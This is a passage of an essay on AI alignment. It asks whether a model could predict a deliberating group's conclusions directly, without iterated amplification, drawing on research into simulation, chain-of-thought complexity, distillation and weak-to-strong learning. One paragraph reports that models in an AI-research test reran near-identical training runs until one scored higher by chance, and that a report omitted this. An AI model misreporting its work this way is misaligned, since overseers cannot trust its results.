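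Memorization makes premise 2 hard to test on the whole historical record. A model that gives the right result for a thousand past inquiries may have learned how inquiries reason, or it may have memorized their reports. Only the first ability would help the river town. A fair test needs deliberations that ended after the model's training cutoff or whose results nobody published.

### Leike's simulated citizens

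Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed training models on deliberation itself, which none of the simulations above did. He wanted AI systems to follow the values of society as a whole, not only those of the companies that build them. *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) starts from the *mini-public*, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question and decide it together. Real mini-publics are too slow and expensive to settle the millions of small value judgements an AI system makes, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.

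Leike's procedure has four steps:

1. The developers collect questions that turn on values.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on them, with AI assistants to supply facts, and the developers record the discussions and results. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views.
3. A language model trains to imitate each participant, given that participant's background.
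4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds hold a simulated discussion, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise turns it into an answer.

This approach emulates every member of the group, which is the first of the three ways to obtain a group's answer. Leike wants a record of the discussion, which a direct predictor would leave out. In one example, a user who objects to a chatbot's answer presses a button to have a simulated mini-public discuss the objection. The user can read the whole discussion or join in.

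Simulating a deliberation may also be cheaper than the sceptic supposes, at least for small groups. Leike calculated that gpt-3.5-turbo cost about 200 times less than the fastest typist on the American minimum wage, so one dollar would pay for a deliberation lasting tens of hours. If simulating a panel of twelve costs a few dollars, there is little reason to predict its conclusion directly and lose the transcript. The case for direct prediction gets stronger as the group grows and its members need to read more of each other's writing.

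Leike considered three ways to measure success. Developers could check how well the model predicts the participants' exact words, but this rewards it for copying turns of phrase. They could ask participants how well the model represents them. Or they could compare the simulated decision with that of a real mini-public, which Leike regards as closest to what matters and the most expensive. Only this measure would test premise 2. Jang and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but their agents had no training on recorded deliberations, so it doesn't show that Leike's third step would fail.

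It does confirm a drawback that Leike's proposal already listed, which is the difficulty of simulating how people learn about a new subject and change their minds. Leike also warned against relying too heavily on simulated democracy for important decisions, and intended it to supplement real institutions.

### Matching the work of top researchers

Chantiel's argument began with imitating researchers, whose relevant conclusions are discoveries. Several tests in 2026 compared models with human researchers, but none of the models had been trained specifically to imitate those researchers.

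The result least favourable to the sceptic comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

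Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and Sol's report didn't mention this. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training, and so probably knew what its researchers had concluded, but neither fully reproduced the original result. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, did best of all the models by partly rebuilding the paper's method.

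Results were more favourable in a test of how well models choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts work under the same conditions and compared the model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

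Opus 5.5 did this without any new ideas in the strict sense. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no such component either, so this result doesn't show that models lack something that top researchers have. About 72 per cent of the experts' submissions combined known techniques, 20 per cent tuned an existing recipe and 8 per cent changed a known technique in some structural way. On problems that allow 40 hours of computing on one chip, the best models can compete with good researchers, and invention may matter little.

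The problems also came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly points out that tests of this type mostly cover tasks where success is easy to verify. An answer to whether the town should build a wall or storage basins is not easy to verify.

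The strongest models still have a lot of room to improve on *RSI Bench*, a newer and broader test. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra closed an average of 29.7 per cent of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score across 45 research tasks. The best possible score is often a perfect one, such as 100 per cent accuracy, so human researchers might not get much further. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the model matches them.

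A model that does better research than people would serve Chantiel's purpose as well as one that imitates them, but it wouldn't serve premise 2 as well. If Opus 5.5 finds a good experiment sooner than the expert, its choice is a poor prediction of what the expert would have done. These tests also compare models with one person working for days, or with the team that wrote one paper. A hundred researchers working together for years would share failures, drop whole lines of research and notice problems that none of them had started with. AI is progressing fast enough that models may soon do all this too. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025. But if models could do all this, that would be a reason to let them do the research themselves, without predicting a group of humans.

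Jaffe and Sherburn ran one test of prediction in the sceptic's sense. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 machine-learning experiments and asked them to predict each score without running the experiment. Guessing that each score would be the same as the last one gives a baseline error, and random variation makes some error unavoidable. The best models had closed about half the gap between the two. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030. This is evidence that a model can sometimes estimate the result of a long computation without carrying it out, although the models could see the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores.

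### How far "already" reaches

Most of the successful predictions relied on help of that sort. The best algorithm of 2018 had other people's answers to the same question, digital twins have hundreds of the same person's answers, and the models that named the Shin-Kori verdict had probably been trained on reports of it. A direct predictor would have much less to work from in the river town. The town has records of smaller decisions and perhaps a survey of its residents, but no earlier month-long assembly on flood defence and no published verdict.

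A sceptic of amplification can say that models already predict many opinions that people hold individually, though sometimes with large errors, and match individual experts on some research tasks with clear scores. Where researchers have compared language models with a real deliberation, the models have failed to reproduce how the discussion unfolded. None of this evidence covers new and difficult questions that take a large group months to answer, and the argument for dropping amplification altogether depends on models predicting those answers.

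Researchers could test premise 2 more directly without much new theory. Before a deliberative poll begins, they could give a model the briefing materials and the first survey, and have it predict the share of participants who will give each answer at the end. They could then compare its error with the error from predicting no change. Doing this for fifty polls would show whether the model had learned anything about deliberation. Researchers would still learn little about questions that no ordinary panel can answer. To test predictions on those, someone would have to bring together a group that can answer them.

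## Whether a group's deliberation can be compressed into a quick prediction

Even if someone brought such a group together, a model could learn to predict its conclusions only if there were a quick way to get from the question to the answer. Premise 3 is that one exists, and Chantiel supports it with the analogy to a planet's gravity.

### Why the shortcut works for gravity

In a cluster of a million stars, every star pulls on every other, which makes about 500 billion pairs. Programs that simulate such clusters save work by sorting the stars into groups. To find the pull on one star, they treat each distant group as a single mass at the group's centre. If a group is too close or too spread out for that, they split it into smaller groups and try again. Cosmologists simplify even further in the simulations that CUNY Graduate Center's *15 Numerical Gravity* (2022) describes, where each particle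 stands for as much matter as millions of suns.

Physics limits the error. Suppose that every star in a group lies within a distance a of the group's centre of mass, and that this centre is a distance r away. Treating the group as one point changes its gravitational potential, from which the program calculates the pull, by a fraction of at most

(a/r)² / (1 − a/r).

The error is at most 1.1 per cent when the group is ten times its own radius away, and about 0.01 per cent when it is a hundred times its radius away. If that isn't accurate enough, the program can store a few more numbers about the group's shape.

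This works because the pulls add up, and because the details of a group's shape matter less the further away it is. The program can therefore choose which stars to lump together before computing the result. Even in physics there are exceptions. According to the CUNY Graduate Center's slides, simulations often have trouble with resonances, in which small pulls repeat in step and build up to a large effect.

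Chantiel's analogy needs something similar for ideas. *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* is about the general question of how few numbers describing one cluster of particles are enough to calculate its effect on another. If the clusters are very far apart, the position of the centre of mass should be enough. In the river town's assembly, a model might summarise the hundred residents of the east bank by the share who favour the wall and how firmly they hold that view. This would work if the rest of the assembly responded only to those two things. But if one of the hundred has discovered that the storage basins would sit on an old waste tip, the summary leaves out the fact that should settle the matter.

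A remark made by only one person can be just as important as one made by many. Chantiel also suggests leaving out people who would contribute nothing, which is reasonable if the model can identify them in advance. Sometimes identifying them requires working through the discussion.

### A vote and a chain of notes

Some group conclusions are nevertheless very easy to predict. Suppose that 101 people vote on which flood defence would cost less over fifty years, and that each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

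Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. This comes to about 98 per cent. A model that can work out the right answer can therefore predict the majority's verdict with 98 per cent accuracy, without knowing anything about any particular voter. If ten people stayed at home, the majority would still be right about 97 per cent of the time. One person's vote changes the result only when the other hundred split evenly, which happens about 1 per cent of the time.

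This calculation only works if the votes are independent. If everyone repeated the same newspaper article, and such articles were right 60 per cent of the time, the group would also be right 60 per cent of the time. But its verdict would be no harder to predict, since the model could predict it from the article alone.

Now suppose the same 101 people each toss a coin in secret. The first writes down 1 for heads or 0 for tails and passes the note on. Each later person switches it to the other number if they tossed heads and leaves it alone if they tossed tails. The final number is the *parity* of the heads, which is 1 if the count of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. If a model ignores any one person's toss, it will predict the final number correctly exactly half the time, which is no better than if it knew none of the tosses.

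No model, however powerful, can predict the final note from the question if the tosses are secret. Listing the tosses in the question makes the task easy, because the model can count the heads without following the note from hand to hand. Similarly, 101 clerks who take turns adding the numbers from 1 to 101 need a hundred additions, but the formula 101 × 102 / 2 gives the total, 5,151, at once. So the length of a deliberation is a poor guide to how hard its conclusion is to predict.

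Private knowledge makes a real assembly hard to predict, because one resident may know about the waste tip and the model may not. It matters less for HCH, the ideal tree of humans consulting humans, if every member is the same official, H, because the tree then contains only H's knowledge and the information in the question. A model that had learned everything H knows would have the information it needs, and the remaining difficulty would be computing the answer.

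### What the whole tree could calculate

The tree can do some extremely large calculations. Suppose that the council and the weather take turns for many years, with the council picking one of two projects and the weather bringing one of two kinds of flood. To work out whether the council can keep the town dry whatever the weather does, an official asks two assistants, one about each possible next move. The official answers yes if either assistant does on the council's turn, but only if both do on the weather's turn. For a game of 50 moves, the full tree contains 2⁵¹ − 1 officials, or over two quadrillion, each of whom has to combine at most two answers.

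PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. Deciding who can force a win in games like this one is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, because a method for such games would give a method for all the others. HCH can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, under the strong assumptions that the tree is as deep as the problem requires, every subquestion fits into one official's session, and no official makes a mistake.

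If an ordinary computer could quickly do each official's work, HCH could solve only problems in PSPACE. The computer could go through the tree one branch at a time and store only the current branch, using little memory but an enormous amount of time.

Most complexity theorists believe that no fast algorithm solves every problem in PSPACE. If they are right, no practical model can predict HCH on every question, however it is trained, so premise 3 is false as a universal claim. But this argument concerns the hardest questions, and a choice between a wall and some basins may be far easier.

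### One pass and many steps

Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, neural networks that process the text so far in a fixed number of layers to produce one token (a word or part of a word). A model that answers at once uses a single pass through those layers. A model that first writes out its reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, makes another pass for every token and can use what it has already written.

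In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the notes add to what a transformer can compute. In the table, n is the length of the question.

| Steps before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class for circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates can count |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still only problems that need very little memory |
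| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in a time limited by a fixed power of n |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, agrees that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. To show what the steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised version of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to look back at earlier text) and a small change to the usual architecture. The limits hold without those assumptions. The conclusion that one pass is weaker than many also depends on the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the larger classes.

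Parity is in TC⁰ because it only requires counting, so a better example of a calculation that resists compression is one in which order matters. A regular twelve-sided solid has 60 positions in which it fills the same space. Working out its final position after a list of rotations takes more than counting how often each rotation occurs, because the same rotations in a different order can give a different result.

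*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to test what transformers can do without writing out steps. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach. Again assuming that TC⁰ is as weak as most theorists think, the ceiling for rotations falls to 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing, as the list grows.

The experiments matched the theory closely. Small transformers that learned to write down the position after each rotation solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the written positions with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. Models without written steps could still solve shorter lists, tracking about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

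A deeper network can therefore handle a longer calculation in one pass, and for any particular length some network may be deep enough. The theorem shows only that no fixed network can handle every length. Training can fail before a calculation becomes too long for the network's depth. When He and colleagues trained networks to write down only some of the positions, so that each step had to combine several rotations, the networks did no better than guessing.

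They also removed the written reasoning of four open models on ordinary mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a standard collection, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 per cent. The largest model solved the most problems without its reasoning, but the share of problems that depended on the reasoning hardly changed with size. On a harder set from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Today's best models are much stronger than these four and can probably do more in a single pass. Still, the results suggest that current training finds no shortcut for many hard questions.

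Distillation doesn't remove the limit. As He and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to give a step-by-step reasoner's answers without the steps still has only one pass to find them. If the ceiling on single-pass performance is low for a task, training on the reasoner's answers won't raise it.

### Shortcuts that training cannot find

A quick calculation may also exist but be very hard to learn from examples. Suppose a question lists the coin tosses of 128 people, but only 64 of them count towards the parity, and the model has to discover which 64 from more than 10³⁷ possibilities. Neural networks usually learn by making small changes that reduce their errors, but here a guess that includes 63 of the right people and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than a guess that gets everyone wrong.

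*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that intermediate supervision solves this problem. The training examples also show the parity of pairs of the people who count, then of groups of four, and so on up to all 64. Each of the first labels depends on only two people, and there are only 8,128 possible pairs. With these labels, even a simple network learns the task in a reasonable time.

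Ordinary algebra can find the hidden group from the final answers if none of them is wrong. But Wies and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn from the answers alone but that a neural network can learn efficiently from the steps. With enough intermediate supervision, a network can learn any problem in P.

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study how many examples a learner needs when each answer comes from applying the same rule T times. They measure the variety of possible rules by their *VC dimension*, D, which is the largest number of cases on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the examples show only final answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to D × T. For some sets of rules, a learner with fewer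 than DT/2 examples will usually be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If D is 10 and the reasoning has 1,000 steps, that threshold is 5,000 examples. When the examples also show the steps, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of T.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, improved on this by showing that a learner that sees the steps needs no more examples for long reasoning than for short. When the learner sees only the answers, the number of examples can grow with T at almost any rate between not at all and in direct proportion. This helps the sceptic, because it means some long deliberations can be learned from their conclusions with few examples. But Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single measure of the rules can, in general, distinguish these cases from those that need many.

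A learner can have enough examples to identify a rule but no efficient way to find it. Joshi and colleagues study rules in which each step is a weighted vote over the last few results. These rules are easy to learn from their steps, but under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them from the final answers alone, even though a moderate number of final answers contain enough information. *CoT Information* (2025) reports simulations of a different learning problem in which showing the steps reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

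These results seem to count less against iterated amplification, even though the next model trains only on the question and the final answer, because the training questions include small ones as well as large ones. By the time M(3), the model from the third round, learns to choose between the wall and the basins, earlier models have learned the upkeep costs and the number of homes at risk from their own labelled examples. The rounds therefore provide much of what intermediate supervision provides, using separate questions instead of written steps. The theorems don't cover this form of training exactly, so how much of the benefit carries over is an open question.

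### Distilling a debate into one model

Groups of language models are much cheaper to convene than groups of people, so researchers can test directly whether one model can learn what a group does. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate each question, then trained a single, usually smaller model on the results. The single model improved by 4.8 per cent on average and did only slightly worse than the full debate.

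The most reliable method used the debaters' reasoning and a second model that scored each step. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also trained models on correct answers alone. The table gives the percentage of questions that five models answered correctly after training on the same kind of question. "Maths" is GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and "medicine" is MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

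| Model | Maths: before | Maths: answers only | Maths: scored reasoning | Medicine: before | Medicine: answers only | Medicine: scored reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 89.1 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 42.3 | 49.5 | 44.5 |
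| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 42.8 | 32.2 | 38.9 | 34.4 |

Training on answers alone made four of the five models worse at maths but all five better at medicine, where it worked clearly better for three of them than training on the debaters' reasoning. Medical exam questions depend largely on facts, which a model can absorb from answers, while maths word problems require several steps in the right order. A direct predictor would presumably do well on the medical questions and badly on the word problems, though this experiment doesn't test that exactly, because the answers came from the benchmark and not from the group.

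The models that learned from the debates replace five reasoners with one, which saves a lot of computation, but they still write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of debaters from five to ten and then twenty, the 8-billion-parameter model improved a little more each time, while the smallest model got no further benefit and sometimes did worse. These models are all very small by current standards, and a larger one might benefit from a larger group.

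Some models seem to develop an internal debate without learning from a real one. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* reports that models rewarded only for correct answers began to question themselves and shift perspective. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside one model that accompanies conversational expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it, the model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle doubled from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and when they reversed it, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped much less. The internal disagreement therefore appears to improve accuracy, and it takes place in the written reasoning that a direct predictor would skip.

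If one model can work through a debate alone, a separate group may be unnecessary. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single models with several kinds of team on questions that require connecting several facts, giving both the same limit on thinking tokens. At every limit except the smallest, the single model was the best system or statistically tied with the best, and it used far fewer tokens than the teams. With 500 tokens, single models averaged 39.0 per cent and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.0. At the smallest limit, 100 tokens, the teams were ahead, but no system had room for useful reasoning.

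Information theory suggests a reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single model has in front of it, and M the messages that members of a team write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't create any. The argument assumes that the single model has everything the team has and makes good use of it. Tran and Kiela accept that teams can catch up when a long or confusing text makes one model overlook what matters. The official in the river town is in that position, with a quarter of an hour and a folder too thick to read.

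This supports a sceptic who wants to replace the group with one capable reasoner. It gives much less support to premise 3, because the single model still worked through each question step by step before answering.

### The same compression inside amplification

The sceptic's best reply is that iterated amplification also needs to compress deliberation. M(10) has to give the answer that a tree of 349,525 officials would give, without running the tree. If no fast model can do that, the tenth round is as useless as the direct predictor. So a defender who argues that deliberation can't be compressed is also arguing against distilling it.

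This is correct for a distilled model that works alone, and the rotations show how the failure would happen. Suppose an official knows only how to combine two rotations. Given a longer list, the official cuts it in half, asks a copy of the model for the overall effect of each half, and combines the two. The model learns lists of 2, 4, 8 and 16 rotations in successive rounds. If it is a four-layer network like those of He and colleagues, it can handle only about 30 rotations, so it starts to make mistakes at 32. The labels for lists of 64 then contain those mistakes, and further rounds make the errors worse. A direct predictor with the same network would also fail on long lists.

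But the town can stop distilling at the model that handles 16 rotations reliably and run the rest of the tree when a question comes in. For a list of 128 rotations, the system cuts the list into eight pieces and gives each to a copy of that model. The model that has learned to imitate the official's part then combines the eight results into four, then two, then one. That takes 15 calls, each well within what the network can do. The same approach would work for the tree of officials if M(8) were still reliable and M(10) were not. The system could put two levels of assisted officials on top of M(8), which would take 21 pieces of work instead of 349,525.

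Ought describes a version of this in which each copy of the human can call further copies, up to a total of n calls. HCH is the case in which n has no limit. The aim is that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of computation should be enough. Nobody has shown that real people or models can meet this standard. Still, unlike a direct predictor, this design has a useful way to put more effort into harder questions.

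A sceptic could copy the method by breaking a long question into pieces for the direct predictor. The predictor would then need training on the pieces as well as on whole questions, and something would have to choose the pieces and combine the results. This would be an amplification step at the time of use, so the sceptic could no longer claim that nobody, human or emulated, needs to deliberate over a new question.

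Letting one model reason at length would be simpler. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer with enough written steps can solve any problem in P, and Tran and Kiela's results suggest that it would often do as well as a team with the same budget. This abandons the strict form of premise 3, because the model now works through steps of its own, but it keeps the more important part of the objection, that developers might not need rounds of assisted humans. They would still have to train the model to reason well about questions like the town's. Developers can check its reasoning on a mathematics problem against a known answer, but for the wall and the basins somebody has to produce that answer first.

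## Where the training examples would come from

Premise 4 is that developers can collect the training examples without iteration. The main reply is that, as OpenAI wrote when it announced iterated amplification, a training signal "has to come from somewhere". For a direct predictor, the obvious source is a large set of questions that a group has already deliberated on and answered. Amplification is a way to make labels that would be impractical to collect like this. A sceptic who starts by supposing that the predictor exists is therefore making a circular argument, because it shows that amplification is unnecessary only for developers who already have what amplification is meant to produce.

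How much this reply is worth depends on what the labels cost and on whether a model could learn from cheaper ones.

### The price of a label

Suppose a person has ten helpers, each of those helpers has ten helpers, and each of those has ten more. This tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. If each of them works for an hour, one label takes 1,111 person-hours and 10,000 labels take 11.1 million. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 6,200 years of work.

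Iterated amplification covers the same tree in four rounds. In the first, a person answers 10,000 questions alone, and M(1) learns from the answers. In each later round, a person answers 10,000 questions with ten copies of the latest model, so M(2) does the work of 11 people, M(3) of 111 and M(4) of 1,111. The four rounds take 40,000 person-hours, or about 22 years of work, which is less than half a per cent of the human time needed for the full tree. They also require 300,000 calls to a model and the computing for training. Once trained, M(4) is the direct predictor the sceptic wanted, since it gives the tree's conclusion from the question alone. Another level of helpers would add 10,000 person-hours to amplification, but would multiply the hours needed for the full tree by ten.

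The calculation assumes, above all, that each round's model is good enough to replace the people below. If M(1) can replace the thousand people at the bottom but M(2) is unreliable, people have to fill the other 111 places, and 10,000 labels take 1.1 million hours. The calculation also assumes that an hour is enough to choose subquestions and combine the answers, and that each round's training questions include the small questions that will come up in later rounds. Finally, it assumes that 10,000 labels are enough for either method. This last assumption probably favours the sceptic, because the learnability theorems suggest that a model can need many more examples when it is trained only on the final answers to long reasoning.

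The same arithmetic explains the one-day limit that Yudkowsky reports in Christiano's scheme, because M(1) has to learn from thousands of complete sessions by real people. Ten thousand one-day sessions take about 45 years of work. If each session lasted a month of 20 working days, they would take about 900 years, and the budget for 10,000 one-day sessions would pay for only 500 month-long ones. The limit applies to each person's session, not to the tree, whose members could together put in centuries of thought.

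An assembly takes far more labor. If the river town convened three hundred residents for a month of full working days, one label would take about 48,000 person-hours, more than all four rounds of amplification.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gives comparable figures from a project with real people, which trained a model to summarise books by splitting the work into smaller summarising tasks. People took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. In the time it took to produce 100,000 small demonstrations and comparisons, they could therefore have summarised at most 2,000 books. Asking each reader for several summaries of the same book might have reduced the reading time per summary, but contractors found it difficult to write several distinct ones. The researchers concluded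 that training on whole books would probably have been infeasible with simple methods, though they didn't try it. Models can now take in a whole book at once, so a shortage of labels for a task in one year is weak evidence that models will never learn it directly.

### Five puzzles without an answer key

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a task when nobody supplied the final answers. They used five kinds of puzzle, each with a large set of facts and questions about them.

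| Task | Question | How to split it | Queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated, say, 50 times? | Find where 25 shuffles take it, then where 25 more take it from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
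| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster that contains point x, in a network of 64 points? | Find a point on the way from x to the labelled point, then ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from s to t, in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match a pattern such as 0??1?0? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

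A short program stood in for the human expert, H. It could split each question, combine the results, and look up single facts, such as whether a link joins two points, always correctly. A second model learned to imitate the program, then worked with copies of the main model to produce the main model's training labels. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew towards 64 whenever the main model could predict its labels with at least 85 per cent accuracy.

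For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained another model on the true answers, also starting with small puzzles. It needed tens of millions of those answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, and needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the expert. The amplified model also trained on very many examples, but the two models used in amplification generated them. This roughly doubled the computation per question, because each label took between three and ten calls to both models.

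The results give limited support to the reply about labels. A model can learn to answer questions when the only expert help it gets is in breaking them up, and learning to break them up took about a thousandth as many examples as learning the answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more queries, but they think the advantage should remain because splitting a question with help is easier than answering it without help.

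However, using a program that never makes a mistake in place of an official with a folder of flood records makes the test much easier. Christiano and colleagues accept that their experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real problems. They could also use their set of training questions unchanged, whereas a developer with a real task would have to design one that covered every subquestion.

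The comparison model also gives the sceptic some support, because it learned all five tasks from only questions and final answers, as a direct predictor would. A computer produced its labels, though, so they required no human work. If a predictor of the 1,111-member tree needed ten million labels from people, producing them would take 11 billion person-hours.

### A hundred people, or a thousand copies of one

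Chantiel first responded to the cost of labels by suggesting that 100 or 1,000 people might be enough, and that fast imitations of individuals could replace them.

Using a smaller group of real people doesn't save enough time. If each person in a group of 100 spends an hour on each label, 10,000 labels take a million person-hours, 25 times as many as the four rounds. Replacing the people with models that imitate them saves much more. Developers could train a model on 10,000 sessions of one person's work, including some in which the person combines helpers' answers. They could then do amplification without iteration by filling every place in the tree with a copy of that model, running the tree on 10,000 questions and training a predictor once on the results.

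Suppose an hour of a person's time costs $20 and a model call that replaces it costs 10 cents. These prices are illustrative and leave out the cost of training. The second tree in the table has two more levels of helpers.

| How developers make the labels | Tree of 1,111 | Tree of 111,111 |
|---|---|---|
| People fill every place | $222 million | $22 billion |
| Copies of one imitator fill every place | $1.31 million | $111 million |
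| Rounds of amplification | $0.83 million | $1.25 million |

For the smaller tree, the sceptic's method costs only about 50% more than amplification, and at five cents a call it would be slightly cheaper. Premise 4 is therefore quite reasonable if Chantiel is right about the size of the group. It is much less reasonable for deeper trees, because each level multiplies the number of calls by ten. Defenders of amplification can also reduce its cost by having a model imitate H's part, as Christiano and colleagues did.

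Imitated labels can be cheap but wrong. The simulated panels on the South Korean reactors cost very little to run, and all six reached the opposite verdict to the real panel. A predictor trained on such labels could learn the imitators' mistakes, but the sceptic needs it to be more accurate than the imitators.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Sometimes a model does do better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first released in 2023, trained strong models on labels produced by much weaker ones. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

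(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on true answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 70, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about a quarter of the gap when trained by the weakest teacher. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when Burns and colleagues added a training term that favoured the student's own confident answers over the labels. On chess puzzles, students learned almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap with teachers close to their own size. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, usually recovering about 10 per cent of the gap. Of the three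 kinds of task, this is the closest to predicting what an assembly would decide.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether several small steps work better than one big one. They trained two models of intermediate size and then the largest, each on labels from the model before it. This worked clearly better than a single step on chess, especially for the larger students, but only slightly better on the language tasks and no better on predicting people's preferences. They suggest that small steps help where a larger gap between teacher and student does harm, as it did in chess. So iteration may be essential for some tasks but not worth the effort for others.

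They warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and that such a model might learn to reproduce its teacher's errors instead of using its own better knowledge. This is awkward for the sceptic because premise 2 requires models of this kind. The better a model can predict a simulated panel, the more easily it can copy the panel's mistakes.

Developers can reduce the damage by throwing out bad labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from a weak teacher's internal activity whether each label was correct. They then trained the student only on the labels that looked most reliable. In tests of general knowledge, this worked statistically as well as training on true answers in five of eight cases, and better in one.

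On chess puzzles, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain in which each student became the next one's teacher. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the largest student solved. When it trained on the same number of true answers instead, it solved 40.0 percent.

| How the largest student learned | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest teacher | 38.1 | 44.1 |
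| At the end of a chain | 39.1 | 48.2 |

Filtered labels beat true answers mainly because of which puzzles the filter kept. The largest student solved 43.6 per cent of puzzles when it trained on the puzzles kept from the smallest teacher with true answers as labels, nearly as many as when it trained on them with the teacher's own labels. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but this doesn't explain the gain at that size, since a selection matched only for difficulty did no better than unfiltered labels. A second family of models did much worse on chess, with its two larger students gaining only about three quarters of what true answers would have added. The chain is good evidence that steps can build on each other, and that they gain little if nobody removes the errors. It doesn't test amplification, though, because no teacher had any help.

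The filter has to learn from true answers. These can come from a different set of questions in the same format, such as another multiple-choice test, but the filter worked less well when the format changed. For the river town, somebody would need similar planning questions with known correct answers.

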